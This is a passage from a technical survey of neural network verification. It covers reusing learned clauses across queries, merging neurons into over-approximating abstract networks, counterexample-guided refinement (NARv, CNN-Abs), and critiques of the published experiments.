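Engineers often run many similar verification queries on one network. For example, they find the largest margin within which an image keeps its label by binary search, with one query per step. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses the clauses learned in earlier queries instead of starting from scratch each time.

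A clause remains valid if the new query is about the same network and both its allowed inputs and its forbidden outputs are subsets of the old ones. If no input within a margin of 0.05 can produce a violation with a certain combination of phases, no input within 0.03 can either. The reverse doesn't hold, so a query can inherit clauses only from queries with larger margins.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou, where CaDiCaL applies the inherited clauses after each round of bound tightening. They don't shorten the clauses, so each one lists every decision on the path to its infeasible case. Such a clause doesn't help in the search tree that produced it, but it can save work in a later query, which starts a new tree.

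They tested three tasks:

- **Largest safe margin.** On 1,000 digit images, the average time per image fell from 316 to 234 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35. The number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.
- **Dividing the input region.** When a query timed out, the procedure halved its input region and passed the clauses on to both halves. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92.
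- **Explaining a decision.** The procedure looked for a small set of pixels that fixes a traffic-sign classifier's answer. The average set shrank from 849 to 844 pixels, which is hardly a difference. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse.

The order of the queries probably limits the gain on the first task. When a binary search proves a margin safe, it tries only larger margins afterwards, so later queries can't reuse the clauses from that proof. They can reuse clauses only from queries that found a violation or ran out of time.

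The second result is surprising because inherited clauses closed a branch or fixed a phase only 1.7 times per task on average. Doing so even once, early in the search, can let the solver skip a large subtree, so this may be enough to explain the speed-up. But Elsaleh and colleagues also changed Marabou so that it can keep the encoded network between queries. If only the incremental version used this feature, it would explain part of the speed-up.

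### Does clause learning help more on larger networks?

NeuralSAT ranked fourth and fifth of six tools on the small ACAS Xu and digit networks, but second or third on larger image networks. Duong and colleagues conjecture that this is because hard queries about large networks leave more time for learned clauses to cut the search. In their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause had 16 literals and so ruled out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ phase combinations.

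This number is weak evidence. A trivial clause from a branch with 16 decisions rules out just as many combinations, and the search has already excluded all of them. Many of the combinations are also impossible from the start because they give stable neurons the wrong phase.

The rankings are not much better as evidence, because fewer tools could handle the larger networks. Only three of the six tools had results on the two benchmarks where NeuralSAT came second. On both, α,β-CROWN verified more queries than NeuralSAT, although the version tested did not learn clauses. Marabou could not run on the larger networks, and NeuralSAT's advantage over it there could come from NeuralSAT's symbolic bounds or its use of a graphics processor.

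The PICID and BICCOS experiments control for these factors better, and neither clearly supports the conjecture. PICID sped up UNSAT queries most on text networks with 128 neurons, by a factor of 5. The factor was 4.6 on the digit networks, which have at least four times as many neurons, and 2.3 on ACAS Xu. BICCOS closed a smaller share of the gap on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose networks have 14 to 32 million parameters, than on the smaller digit and CIFAR-10 networks.

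BICCOS's running times suggest the opposite. Its average time per verified query fell from 28.9 to 13.9 seconds on TinyImageNet but rose from 3.5 to 5.6 seconds on the digit network. These benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as size, so size may not explain the difference. A direct test would run the same verifier with and without clause learning on networks that differ only in size.

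## Shrinking a network by merging neurons

Tighter bounds and learned clauses shorten the search, but the solver still works with every neuron in the network. Verifying a smaller network instead may be faster, but the smaller network must over-approximate the original. Ordinary compression techniques, such as deleting small weights, don't guarantee an over-approximation.

In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) merge neurons to build an abstract network whose output is never below the original's. So if the abstract network's output never exceeds some limit, the original's doesn't either.

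### Reducing the property to one output

The method needs a network with a single output y, and a forbidden output of the form y > c for some constant c. Most other properties fit this form after the addition of a few neurons. Suppose the forbidden outputs are "y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃". Two new neurons compute

t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃)

and a new output z adds them up. Since neither can be negative, z is above 0 exactly when at least one of the two inequalities holds, so the forbidden output becomes z > 0. A robustness query with nine wrong classes needs nine such ReLUs (if ties don't count as violations). For an "and", the new output has to be the smallest of the differences instead of a sum, and ReLUs can compute this too, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

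*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) proposes another way to merge neurons, and objects that the earlier method grows exponentially with the number of outputs. That doesn't seem true of the reduction above, which adds about one ReLU per comparison.

### Splitting neurons by their effect on the output

To merge neurons safely, the method has to know whether a higher value of a neuron raises or lowers the output. A typical hidden neuron can do either, because it raises the output along some paths and lowers it along others. Elboher and colleagues therefore split each hidden neuron into copies that each push in one direction. They call a neuron "inc" if increasing its value pushes the output up, and "dec" if decreasing its value pushes the output up. The split has two steps:

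1. Replace each hidden neuron by two copies with the same incoming weights, and therefore the same value. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones.
2. Go backwards from the output, which is inc. Split each copy again, so that one part leads only to inc neurons and the other only to dec neurons.

A positive outgoing weight gives a neuron the same direction as the neuron it feeds into, and a negative weight gives it the opposite direction. For example, a neuron with outgoing weights of 3 to an inc neuron, 2 to a dec neuron and −1 to another inc neuron becomes three neurons: an inc neuron with weight 3, a dec neuron with weight 2 and a dec neuron with weight −1.

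The new network gives the same output as the original for every input, but it can have up to four times as many hidden neurons. The 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network can become 1,200, and merging must then remove more than 900 of them to make the network smaller than the original.

### Merging, and why it is safe

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same layer, have the same direction and have outgoing weights of the same sign. The merged neuron gets these weights:

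- **Incoming:** from each neuron in the previous layer, the larger of the two original weights if the neurons are inc, and the smaller if they are dec.
- **Outgoing:** to each neuron in the next layer, the sum of the two original weights.

A bias counts as an incoming weight from a neuron whose value is always 1. The merged neuron has the same type as the two it replaces, so merging can continue until each hidden layer has at most four neurons. For ACAS Xu, this means at most 24 hidden neurons.

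Elboher and colleagues omit the short proof that merging never lowers the output. Let v₁ and v₂ be the values of two inc neurons, and let v be the value of the merged neuron.

1. The values coming from the previous layer are non-negative. Multiplying such a value by the larger of two weights gives at least as much as multiplying it by either one. The merged neuron's weighted sum is therefore at least as large as both original sums. A ReLU preserves this order, so v is at least v₁ and at least v₂.
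2. If the original outgoing weights to some neuron are u₁ and u₂, the merged neuron contributes (u₁ + u₂)v, which equals u₁v + u₂v. The later layers therefore compute what they would have computed in the original network if v₁ and v₂ had both risen to v.
3. Both neurons are inc, so raising their values can't lower the output.

For dec neurons, the smaller weights make v no larger than either v₁ or v₂, and lowering dec neurons also can't lower the output. Each further merge keeps the output the same or raises it, so the result holds for any number of merges.

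The proof uses the direction of the neurons but not the sign of their outgoing weights. One inc copy could keep both its positive weights to inc neurons and its negative weights to dec neurons, so two copies per neuron would be enough instead of four. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022) likewise give the condition for merging only in terms of inc and dec in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*.

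### Two neurons into one

Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(0.8x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The property is that y never reaches 2.5. Both hidden neurons have an outgoing weight of 1, so both are inc and can merge without any splitting. The larger incoming weights are 1 (from 1 and 0.8) and −1 (from −2 and −1), and the outgoing weights add up to 2. The merged network computes

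2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The merged network's largest output is 2, when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. This proves the property with one neuron instead of two. The original network's largest output, for the same input, is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.

The gap between the networks' outputs varies with the input. It is 0.2 at this point, but for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 the original gives 0.3 and the merged network gives 1. If the property were that y never reaches 1.9, the original network would still satisfy it, but the merged network would give a spurious counterexample and need refinement.

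The example also shows why the inputs must not be negative. If x₁ and x₂ are both −1, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0.2, so y is 1.2, but the merged network gives 0. The first step of the proof fails because the larger weight gives the smaller product when the input is negative. Later layers can't have this problem because they receive the outputs of ReLUs. Measuring each input from its lower bound solves it for the first hidden layer. An input x between −1 and 1 becomes x′ = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 2, and changing the biases compensates for the shift. ACAS Xu needs this because its angles can be negative.

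### Choosing what to merge

The final network depends on which neurons are grouped together, not on the order of the merges, and a poor grouping makes the abstract network less precise. One of Elboher and colleagues' heuristics computes the largest difference between corresponding incoming weights for each pair of neurons, then merges the pair with the smallest result. In their example, three neurons have the incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). The largest difference is 3 for the first and second neurons, 2 for the second and third, and 1 for the first and third, so the first and third merge. The heuristic stops when the abstract network violates the property at one of a set of sample inputs. A simpler option is to merge as much as possible from the start.

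The merged network is an ordinary ReLU network, so any verifier for such networks can take it as input. It is valid for all non-negative inputs, so it can be reused for queries about different input regions as long as they have the same output property.

How much the method shrinks a network depends on the query. Elboher and colleagues used Marabou to check two rules on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and solved 58 of these 90 queries. After refinement, which undoes some of the merges, the abstract networks that settled those 58 queries had 385 neurons on average, more than the original's 310 (including inputs and outputs). On 805 robustness queries, the corresponding average was 104.

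### Intervals instead of single weights

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, merge neurons without splitting them first. The weights and biases of their abstract network are intervals, so the network has a set of possible outputs for a given input, one for each way of choosing a number from every interval. This set must contain the original network's output.

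When n neurons merge into one, the interval for an outgoing weight runs from n times the smallest original weight to n times the largest. The factor of n is needed because the merged neuron replaces the sum of n neurons' contributions. Without it, the abstraction is unsound. Suppose two hidden neurons each copy an input of 1 and pass it on with a weight of 1, so the output is 2. If the intervals ran only from the smallest original weight to the largest, each would contain only the number 1, and the output after merging would be 1. When two pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers merge and the four weights between them are 7, 8, 10 and 11, the new interval is [14, 22].

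In the proof, the merged neuron takes the average of the original neurons' values. If the values are v₁, …, vₙ and their average is v, the original neurons contribute w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ to a neuron in the next layer. Dividing this sum by v gives a single weight with the same effect. That weight lies between n times the smallest wᵢ and n times the largest, so it is in the interval. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state this step for all real numbers, but it can fail if some of the values are negative. If the values are 1 and −1, their average is 0, so the merged neuron contributes 0 whatever its weight, even when the original neurons' contribution is not 0. This does not affect the method, because it merges only hidden neurons, whose values are never negative.

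In the two-neuron example, this method gives

2 · ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

with w₁ between 0.8 and 1 and w₂ between −2 and −1. The largest output is again 2. The advantage over the first method is that there is also a lower bound: for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is between 1.6 and 2. The intervals are looser when the outgoing weights differ. If these were 1 and 3, the first method would use their sum, 4, while the interval would be [2, 6].

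Most verifiers don't directly accept a network whose weights are intervals. If the solver treated each weight as a variable, it would have to multiply two variables, which linear arithmetic doesn't allow. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal avoid this with two inequalities per neuron, one using the lowest weights and the other the highest. This gives a mixed-integer program that Gurobi can solve, but the inequalities are correct only if the incoming values are non-negative.

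They tested the method on ACAS Xu and reported detailed results for one network. They reduced it to 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 neurons, presumably per layer since there are six hidden layers, and tried 30 random groupings for each size. Gurobi never finished on the original network. It solved the abstract ones, but the running time rose steeply with their size. With only two neurons, the upper bound on the output varied by a factor of 2 between groupings, so random grouping loses a lot of precision. The experiment computed output ranges without checking any safety rule, so it doesn't show whether the ranges were narrow enough to be useful.

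The proof covers only ReLUs and intervals. *Abstract Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theory to other activation functions and to other ways of describing sets of weights.

### Clustering neurons that behave alike

DeepAbstract merges neurons that behave similarly, whereas the first two methods use only the network's weights. It runs the network on sample inputs and records each neuron's values. It then uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group neurons in the same layer that have similar values. From each group, it keeps the neuron closest to the centre, with its incoming weights unchanged, and gives it the sum of the group's outgoing weights.

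Merging neurons this way produces an ordinary network, but not an over-approximation. Its output can be above or below the original's, so an UNSAT verdict on the small network does not by itself prove anything about the original. An engineer could avoid this problem by deploying the small network instead. Ashok and colleagues tested how far they could shrink digit-recognition networks while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy. In networks with six hidden layers, they could remove 6% of the neurons with 50 neurons per layer, 30% with 200, and 62% with 1,000. This suggests that wide networks contain many redundant neurons.

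To prove something about the original, they take the bounds that DeepPoly computes for the small network and widen them at every layer. The amount of widening depends on the distance between each removed neuron and the one that represents it. Any other verifier would need a similar procedure of its own. The table shows the results for a digit network with six layers of 300 neurons and 200 images:

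| Neurons removed | Images proved robust on the original | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 197 | 48 |
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 |
| 15.3% | 190 | 36 |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 |

In the last row, DeepPoly could still verify the small network for 196 images, but the widened bounds were too loose to prove anything about the original network.

Ashok and colleagues measure the distances on the sample inputs, but a robustness proof has to cover every input in a region around the image, so even the successful proofs assume that the distances are no larger elsewhere in the region. Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 0.5), and the only sample is x = 0.5. Both neurons have the value 0.5 there, so the distance is 0 and the bounds don't widen. If x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the sum of the two neurons can reach 1.3, but twice the first neuron only reaches 1.2. The guarantee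 therefore needs a bound on the distance over the whole region, which samples can't provide.

### Merging neurons with similar bounds

In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) get such a guarantee by computing bounds for a particular set of inputs before they merge anything. Their method groups neurons whose outputs all stay within a tolerance δ of some common value. It then deletes the group and adds to the next layer's biases the range of values the group could have contributed. The method is part of CORA, which entered the 2026 competition.

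*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) gives a small example. Two neurons always output 0, and a third outputs a value between 0.09 and 0.11 and has an outgoing weight of −5. Deleting all three adds the interval [−0.55, −0.45] to the output's bias.

This is sound because the deleted neurons' actual contribution always lies in the interval. The argument holds whatever the signs of the weights or inputs, and for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately, including the sigmoid. But the abstract network is valid only for the chosen input set and its subsets. Each new image therefore requires a new reduction, though a search that divides the input region can reuse the same one.

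For the deleted neurons, the method amounts to interval arithmetic. In the two-neuron example, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.8. A tolerance of 0.5 would delete both and leave an output between 0 and 1.8. This upper bound happens to be exact, and is tighter than the bound of 2 from the other methods. But in general, the deleted neurons lose all connection to the input, so the method works best on neurons that hardly vary.

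The reduced network's weights are single numbers but its biases are intervals, so it isn't quite an ordinary network. It is easy to convert because a bias is only added, not multiplied. Elboher, Isac and colleagues describe two ways to convert it for Marabou. One replaces each neuron's linear equation with two inequalities. The other adds an input variable for each interval bias and connects it directly to the neuron with a weight of 1.

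Ladner and Althoff choose the tolerance automatically. They start with a very small network and enlarge it if the proof fails, up to the size of the original. They also apply the method to convolutional networks, where neighbouring pixels often have similar values. For one CIFAR-10 image of a truck, with a margin of 0.01, 21 groups were enough to cover all 3,072 values.

On three networks that classify digits, with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons, merging left only 5% to 15% of the neurons on average, again with a margin of 0.01. CORA could still verify all the images tested. Ladner and Althoff contrast this with DeepAbstract, where 80% to 90% of the neurons remain if the result must also hold for the original network. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since DeepAbstract builds one network for many images and CORA builds a new one for each.

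Another experiment varied the tolerance on two digit networks with six layers of 200 neurons, one with sigmoids and one with ReLUs. The margin was 0.005:

| Tolerance δ | Sigmoid: neurons left | Images verified | ReLU: neurons left | Images verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 51% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

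A larger tolerance removes many more neurons from the sigmoid network but makes almost no difference to the ReLU network, so nearly all the neurons deleted from the ReLU network must have outputs within 0.0001 of 0. Most of them are probably always inactive on the chosen inputs. Deleting them makes each computation faster, but a solver with good bounds would have identified them as stable and never split on them. The search on ReLU networks like this one therefore becomes easier by less than the reduction in size would suggest.

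## Refining the merged network with counterexamples

If a merged network violates a property, the original network may still satisfy it. Elboher and colleagues therefore apply the CEGAR loop from the first section to merged networks. They run a verifier on the merged network, test any counterexample on the original, and split a merged neuron if the counterexample is spurious.

### The loop

In the two-neuron example, suppose the forbidden output is y ≥ 1.9. The verifier may return the input (1, 0), where the merged network 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 2. On this input the original network outputs 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting the only merged neuron restores the original network, and the second query returns UNSAT. The loop takes two queries here, while verifying the original network directly would take one.

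The loop is sound if the verifier is, and it ends if the verifier always finishes. All merging happens before the first query and each later round undoes some of it, so after finitely many rounds no merged neurons remain and no counterexample can be spurious. For an ACAS Xu network, the merged network can grow from 24 hidden neurons to 1,200 during refinement, because neurons are copied before merging. If each round splits off one neuron, the loop can take more than 1,100 rounds, and its last query can be on a network four times the size of the original. An implementation could avoid this by switching to the original network after a certain number of rounds.

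### Where to start and what to split

Merging as much as possible at the start gives easier queries but more spurious counterexamples than stopping at the first violation on a sample input. Elboher and colleagues expected stopping earlier to be faster, but on ACAS Xu full merging was almost always faster. They suggest that Marabou solved the small queries so quickly that the extra refinement rounds didn't matter.

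To choose the neuron to split, they compare the two networks at the spurious counterexample. Every original neuron that belongs to a merged group gets a score, which is the product of two numbers:

- the largest difference between one of its incoming weights and the corresponding weight of the merged neuron
- the difference between its value and the merged neuron's value at the counterexample

The neuron with the highest score leaves its group. In their example, three neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3) are merged into one neuron with weights (4, −1). For the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the original neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has the value 4. The scores are 3 × 3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third, so the first neuron splits off and the other two stay merged.

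One split may not remove the counterexample. The score is only a heuristic, and a poor choice slows verification but can't make a verdict wrong.

### The 2020 experiments

Elboher and colleagues compared the loop, with full merging and Marabou as its verifier, to Marabou on its own. Each query had a 20-hour limit. The safety queries were the 90 ACAS Xu queries about distant intruders from the previous section. The robustness queries used 20 input points per network and a margin of 0.1. The median times cover only the queries that both programs solved.

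| Queries | Solved by the loop | Solved by Marabou | Median time, loop | Median time, Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 safety | 58 | 35 | 1,045 s | 63,671 s |
| 900 robustness | 805 | 893 | 0.026 s | 15.07 s |

On the safety queries, the loop was about 60 times as fast, even though its final networks averaged 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the original. Elboher and colleagues presumed that these networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. Another likely reason is that some of the 385 neurons were copies of each other. Copies have the same weighted sum and are therefore always in the same phase, so there are fewer independent cases than there would be with 385 distinct neurons.

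Of the robustness queries, the loop failed on 95 and Marabou on only 7, but when the loop succeeded it was usually much faster. Its median time of 0.026 seconds suggests that a tiny network was often enough. The choice of queries probably helped. Elboher and colleagues picked inputs at which the best advisory was far ahead of the second-best, and asked only whether these two could change places. A coarse network can rule that out more easily when the gap is large. The times also appear to cover only Marabou's work and not the building and refining of the networks, which could matter when the queries take a fraction of a second.

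### Reusing what earlier rounds ruled out

Each round starts a new search, although its network differs from the previous one in only a few neurons. In their 2022 paper on residual reasoning, Elboher and colleagues carry clauses from one round to the next.

Suppose the verifier finds that no violation exists when a certain merged inc neuron is active. A counterexample with that neuron inactive then turns out to be spurious, and the neuron splits into neurons 1 and 2. The next search can start with the clause

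neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is inactive

To see why, suppose the refined network had a violation with both neurons active. The merged neuron's weighted sum is at least as large as each of theirs, so the merged neuron would also be active for that input. The merged network's output is at least as high as the refined network's, so the input would violate the property in the merged network too, which the verifier has already ruled out. For dec neurons, the roles of active and inactive are reversed.

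The argument supports the stronger conclusion that neurons 1 and 2 must both be inactive on any input that violates the property on the refined network, so the solver could fix both phases at once. Any such input also violates the property on the merged network, so the merged neuron must be inactive on it. The merged neuron's weighted sum is then at most 0, and the sums of neurons 1 and 2 are no larger.

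The clause needs extra conditions if the verifier had already split on other neurons when it ruled out the active phase. The new search must have made the same choices in the earlier layers and in the neuron's own layer. In later layers, it must have made every inc neuron active and every dec neuron inactive, because those phases are certain to carry over from the refined network to the merged one. This last condition is very restrictive for neurons near the input, but it has no effect for neurons in the last hidden layer because no hidden layers follow.

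Elboher and colleagues added this method to Marabou and compared it with the ordinary loop on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, with a two-hour limit:

| | Ordinary loop | With residual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 125 | 102 |
| Solved only by this version | 5 | 28 |
| Faster by more than 5 seconds | 119 | 188 |
| Average search states per query | 7.2 | 5.6 |

The improvement is modest. With only about seven states per query, the ordinary loop left little search to save, and managing the clauses took 82 of the 885 seconds that an average query needed. The method also requires changes inside the verifier, whereas the ordinary loop can use any verifier as it is. Because the method undoes merges in reverse order, it can't use the counterexample to choose which neuron to split.

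### Raising the limit on the output

In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022), Cohen, Elboher and colleagues try to avoid spurious counterexamples by changing the property along with the network. If the merged network's output always exceeds the original's by at least d, a forbidden output of y > c for the original can become y > c + d for the merged network.

In their example, the input x lies between 20 and 21, and the network computes

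y = 3 · ReLU(10x) + 4 · ReLU(x)

The forbidden output is y > 800. The original network outputs 34x, which is at most 714, so the property holds. Merging the two neurons gives 7 · ReLU(10x), which lies between 1,400 and 1,470, so every allowed input is a spurious counterexample. The lowest merged output exceeds the highest original output by 1,400 − 714 = 686, so the limit can rise by that amount, from 800 to 1,486. The merged network never exceeds this new limit, so the query is UNSAT without any refinement.

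This example is flawed because the calculation used the fact that the original's output is at most 714, which already proves that the output never exceeds 800. The same problem affects the method in general. The method sets d to L − U if this is positive and to 0 otherwise, where L is the lower bound on the merged network's output and U is the upper bound on the original's.

- If U is at most c, the property holds, and no query is necessary.
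- If U is above c and d is positive, the new limit is c + L − U, which is less than L. The merged network's output is never below L, so every allowed input violates the new limit.

Raising the limit this way can therefore help only when the bound U has already proved the property. Comparing the two networks' outputs on each input, instead of bounding them separately, could give a larger d and avoid this problem.

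Cohen and colleagues nevertheless report large gains over the ordinary refinement loop. They used robustness queries with a time limit of two hours for ACAS Xu and three days for three digit-recognition networks.

| Benchmark | Hidden neurons | Finished by the ordinary loop | Finished with raised limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 397 | 851 |
| Digits 1 | 144 | 396 | 576 |
| Digits 2 | 320 | 230 | 718 |
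| Digits 3 | 224 | 595 | 529 |
| Total | | 1,618 | 2,674 |

They attribute the improvement to fewer spurious counterexamples, but the algebra suggests that it comes from the bounds on the original network. The ACAS Xu results are also consistent with this. The method finished 851 queries with symbolic bounds and 833 with DeepPoly, but only 397 with interval arithmetic, the same number as the ordinary loop. A fairer baseline would first check whether U is at most c and run the loop only if it isn't.

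The ACAS Xu baseline was also unusually weak. The ordinary loop timed out on 501 of the 900 queries here, but on only 116 of what appear to be the same queries in the residual reasoning experiments, which had the same time limit. Among the queries that both versions finished, the ordinary loop was faster on 272 and the new version on 115.

### Freezing neurons as well as merging them

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) introduced NARv, a tool that changes most parts of the loop. It makes at most two copies of each hidden neuron instead of four, because it separates only inc from dec neurons. It also has a second way to remove a neuron, called freezing, which replaces an inc neuron with its upper bound or a dec neuron with its lower bound. Neither replacement can lower the output. Because the frozen neuron is constant, NARv adds its contribution to the next layer's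 biases and deletes the neuron.

Freezing resembles Ladner and Althoff's method, which replaces neurons with intervals, but freezing keeps only the endpoint that raises the output. The result is an ordinary network that any ReLU verifier can take as input. As with their method, the network is valid only for the input region used to compute the bounds.

In the two-neuron example, h₂ is at most 0.8. Freezing it gives

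y = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 0.8

which is at most 1.8. This proves that y never reaches 1.9, with one neuron and no refinement. However, NARv would probably not find this solution. It estimates the loss of precision from each possible step and takes the step with the smallest loss. Its formulas give a loss of about 0.21 for merging the two neurons and 0.4 for freezing h₂, so it would merge them and get the spurious counterexample.

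After a spurious counterexample, NARv undoes merges and freezes until the counterexample disappears, and only then calls the verifier again. At each step it chooses the change that has distorted a neuron's value most at the counterexample. It can't undo the changes in an arbitrary order, because merges in neighbouring layers affect each other. Suppose inc neurons 1 and 2 feed into inc neurons 3 and 4, with weights of 1 from neuron 1 to 3 and from neuron 2 to 4, and 0 for the other two connections.

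- Merging 3 and 4 first, then 1 and 2, gives a weight of max(1, 0) + max(0, 1) = 2.
- Merging 1 and 2 first, then 3 and 4, gives max(1 + 0, 0 + 1) = 1.

The two networks differ, though both are valid over-approximations. The previous section's rule that only the grouping matters, not the order, therefore holds within a layer but not across neighbouring layers. NARv keeps a graph of the dependencies between changes, and undoes a change only if no remaining change depends on it. Liu and colleagues prove that every network refined this way is still an over-approximation.

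The table compares NARv with the 2020 loop on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each of four margins. All versions used Marabou, with a one-hour limit. The last three columns give the average number of hidden neurons in the network that settled the query.

| Margin | Solved: NARv | 2020 loop, sampled stop | 2020 loop, full merging | Neurons: NARv | 2020 loop, sampled stop | 2020 loop, full merging |
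|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 | 271 | 860 | 828 |
| 0.02 | 881 | 815 | 731 | 210 | 882 | 824 |
| 0.03 | 893 | 497 | 368 | 212 | 887 | 784 |
| 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 | 229 | 884 | 684 |

The original networks have 300 hidden neurons. The 2020 loop ended with networks two to three times that size, while NARv's final networks were 10% to 30% smaller than the originals. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the fourfold copying, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of copying from that of freezing.

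These results conflict with the 2020 experiments, in which the networks that settled robustness queries averaged only 104 neurons and full merging worked better than stopping based on sampled inputs. The earlier queries may have been easier because of how Elboher and colleagues selected them. The new comparison also doesn't test Marabou on its own, so it doesn't show whether NARv improves on direct verification for ACAS Xu.

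Liu and colleagues did make that comparison on image networks, with a limit of ten hours per query. The table gives the results for a digit network with two layers of 256 neurons, with 25 queries per margin. The average times seem to count each timeout as ten hours.

| Margin | Marabou | NARv with Marabou | Planet | NARv with Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 (60 s) | 25 (100 s) | 25 (366 s) | 25 (119 s) |
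| 0.03 | 22 (7,085 s) | 25 (972 s) | 25 (1,182 s) | 25 (260 s) |
| 0.04 | 15 (17,063 s) | 25 (2,458 s) | 25 (1,143 s) | 25 (454 s) |
| 0.05 | 7 (28,465 s) | 20 (8,057 s) | 25 (1,276 s) | 25 (586 s) |

Of 48 queries about a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 100 neurons, Marabou solved 16 alone and 34 with NARv, and Planet solved 1 alone and 21 with NARv. NARv's evaluation is the best evidence that refining merged networks can beat direct verification, since it covers two verifiers and two kinds of images. The choice of verifier also mattered, as Planet alone was faster than NARv with Marabou on the digit network at the two largest margins.

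### Cutting connections in convolutional networks

A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small window of the layer before it. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, use this structure in a tool called CNN-Abs, which cuts connections instead of merging neurons:

1. Choose the deepest convolutional or max-pooling layer that has no fully connected layer before it.
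2. Compute bounds for the neurons in this layer and cut their incoming connections. Each neuron becomes an extra input that can take any value within its bounds.
3. Delete all earlier neurons that no longer influence the output.
4. If the verifier returns a spurious counterexample, restore the connections of the most important neurons, along with the earlier neurons they depend on.

This is an over-approximation because the real values always lie within the bounds. However, the extra inputs can also take combinations of values that no image produces. Suppose two neurons both copy an input x between −1 and 1, and the output is their difference, which is always 0. If the second neuron becomes a free input between −1 and 1, the output can be anything from −2 to 2. This range is enough to prove that the original output never reaches 5, but not that it never reaches 1, although both are true.

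Cutting a few connections in a fully connected network would rarely allow any neurons to be deleted, because each neuron usually feeds into every neuron of the next layer. In a convolutional network, a neuron with no connections left can be deleted along with a cone of earlier neurons.

The method depends on good bounds, so Ostrovsky and colleagues also developed a tighter linear relaxation for max-pooling. In their small example, interval arithmetic and the best earlier relaxation both bound the output by 7, while the new one gives 6.5.

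Five ways of ranking neurons by importance, such as by distance from the centre of the image or by average value on test images of the same class, gave similar results. With the same-class ranking, CNN-Abs solved 1.13 times as many queries as plain Marabou, out of 900 robustness queries about three digit-recognition networks with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons. Each query had a one-hour limit and concerned only the second most likely digit. On the queries that both solved, CNN-Abs's average time was 16% lower and its median time 25% lower.

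Nearly all of this gain came from UNSAT queries, including 61 on which plain Marabou had timed out. Most UNSAT queries ended on a small network after few refinements, while SAT queries often continued until refinement had restored the whole network. Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that gradual refinement is ineffective. A simpler scheme that tries one or two small networks and then the original might therefore keep most of the benefit.

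### When direct verification is faster

SAT queries, where the original network has a violation, are a weak point of any such loop. A verifier stops at the first violation it finds, and a coarse network can have many spurious violations for every real one, so the loop may need many rounds to find a real one. An adversarial attack on the original network could settle many of these queries before the loop starts. Cohen and colleagues mention a related variant that runs such attacks during the loop.

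UNSAT queries can also take longer, because each round is a complete verification query and an unsuccessful round usually contributes only one counterexample. If the property holds by a narrow margin, almost any merge can break it, and the loop goes through a series of growing networks before reaching one that is precise enough. CNN-Abs limits the time that can be wasted by giving each query about an abstract network at most 800 seconds of its one-hour budget.

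The loop isn't worthwhile for easy queries either. At the smallest margin in the digit experiment, NARv took 100 seconds with Marabou, while Marabou alone took 60. Liu and colleagues suggest trying a faster, incomplete method first and running the loop only if that fails.

### Faster back-end verifiers

These experiments used Planet, which dates from 2017, or versions of Marabou from 2022 or earlier. The NARv results suggest that a faster verifier gains less from the loop, though two verifiers on one network are too few to establish a trend. At all four margins on the digit network, the verifier that was faster by itself gained less. At a margin of 0.04, for example, NARv made Marabou about seven times as fast and Planet, the faster of the two, 2.5 times as fast. Planet still ran faster with NARv at every margin.

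Verifiers have since gained more speed than the loop provided. On the 2020 safety queries that both programs solved, the median time was almost 18 hours for Marabou alone and 17 minutes with the loop. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT took 1 to 10 seconds per query on similar rules about distant intruders, without the loop but on faster hardware. Even a few rounds of building and checking abstract networks could take longer than that.

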